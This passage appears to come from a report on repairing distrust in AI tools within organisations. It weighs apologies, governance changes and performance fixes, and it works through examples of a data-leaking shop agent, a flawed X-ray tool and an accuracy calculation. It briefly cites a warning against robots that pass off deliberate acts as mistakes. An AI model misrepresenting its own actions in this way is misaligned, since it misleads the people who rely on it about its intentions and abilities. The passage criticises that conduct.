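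The same research advises organisations to be open about conflicts between their values. Duke Today's *Americans Have Lost Trust in Institutions. What Can Organizations Do?* (2026) gives the example of health care companies, where the demand for efficiency can clash with what patients expect. A hospital that buys an AI tool partly to save money could tell its staff so and say which savings it would refuse to make. Staff might still object, but they would have less reason to suspect a hidden motive.

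### When the diagnosis is wrong

A remedy aimed at the wrong kind of distrust can increase the harm as well as waste money. Suppose the shop whose agent leaks customers' addresses announces that the agent now resolves 99% of requests correctly. The customers had not complained about unresolved requests, so they may conclude that the shop doesn't understand the problem or doesn't care about it.

The shop might also be persuaded by its own announcement and give the agent more work. If the agent leaks one address per 1,000 requests and handles 10,000 requests a month, it leaks ten addresses a month. If the shop doubles that workload because of the better accuracy score, the agent will leak 20. The score is true, but relying on it would double the harm that customers were worried about.

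The opposite mistake, responding to doubts about a tool's accuracy with changes in governance, can be just as serious. If doctors reject an X-ray tool because it misses collapsed lungs, their hospital could appoint an ethics committee, publish its principles and renegotiate the vendor's contract, but the tool would still miss collapsed lungs. If these measures persuaded the doctors to follow it, patients would be worse off than if the hospital had done nothing.

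Asking people what would have to change before they used a system is a sensible start, but they may not give their real reason for distrusting it. An employee who fears dismissal might find it safer to complain about accuracy. People can also disagree about the same case, as the analyst and the manager at GlobalTech did over the overheating warnings. An organisation can test whether accuracy matters by giving some teams a more accurate version of the system and changing nothing else. If those teams override it less than the others do, at least part of the distrust was performance-based.

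When a system has several problems, the order of the remedies matters. If the main problem with the Scandinavian firm's map of expertise was hidden data, the firm needed to deal with employees' fear before improving the algorithm. If staff only find a tool inaccurate, a long consultation about management's intentions would just delay fixing it.

### Should a remedy restore trust?

One objection to research on repairing trust is that increasing trust is the wrong aim. Trust is useful only if the system deserves it, and an apology can increase trust without changing the system. An organisation should therefore judge a remedy by whether people rely on the system when they have good reason to, not by whether they feel better about it.

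The experiments on apology and denial support this objection. Kim and colleagues' results imply that a dishonest accountant can win back the most trust by lying, if nobody finds out. Sebo and colleagues warn against designing robots to do the same, because a robot that passes off a deliberate act as a mistake misleads people about its intentions and abilities.

Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, found that raising trust and making it appropriate can require different explanations. In their experiment, 160 people estimated the calories in food from pictures and chose whether to rely on their own estimate or an AI agent's. The agent's explanations emphasised honesty about its abilities and confidence, transparency about how it reached its estimate, or fairness, meaning openness about possible bias in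 its data or algorithm. Explanations that emphasised honesty built and restored trust best, but participants' trust matched the agent's performance most often when it told them about possible bias.

Persuading staff to rely more on a tool can make their decisions less accurate. Suppose staff working alone are right in 80% of cases, and a tool is right in 70%. If they follow the tool in 40% of cases, chosen more or less at random, they will be right 76% of the time. An apology that persuades them to follow it in 60% of cases will lower their accuracy to 74%. If the organisation instead retrains the tool until it is right in 90% of cases, their accuracy will rise to 84% even if they still follow it only 40% of the time.

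Trust still matters in this example, however. Once the tool is right in 90% of cases, persuading staff to follow it in 60% of cases raises their accuracy further, to 86%. Distrust can outlast its cause, as it did in the Paderborn experiment, so an organisation may need to improve a system and also show people that it has improved. To address performance-based distrust, it could publish the new error rate. For value-based distrust, it could let staff watch the payment system reject an unauthorised refund. An apology is more informative when it comes with such evidence, like the balanced shortlists that followed the apology in Langer and colleagues' study.

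In this objection, "justified" has to mean more than "accurate", or all distrust that isn't about performance would count as a mistake. A welfare applicant may have good reason to oppose a system that never makes an error. An organisation that takes the objection seriously therefore has to accept that some remedies should lead people to rely on a system less, or not at all.
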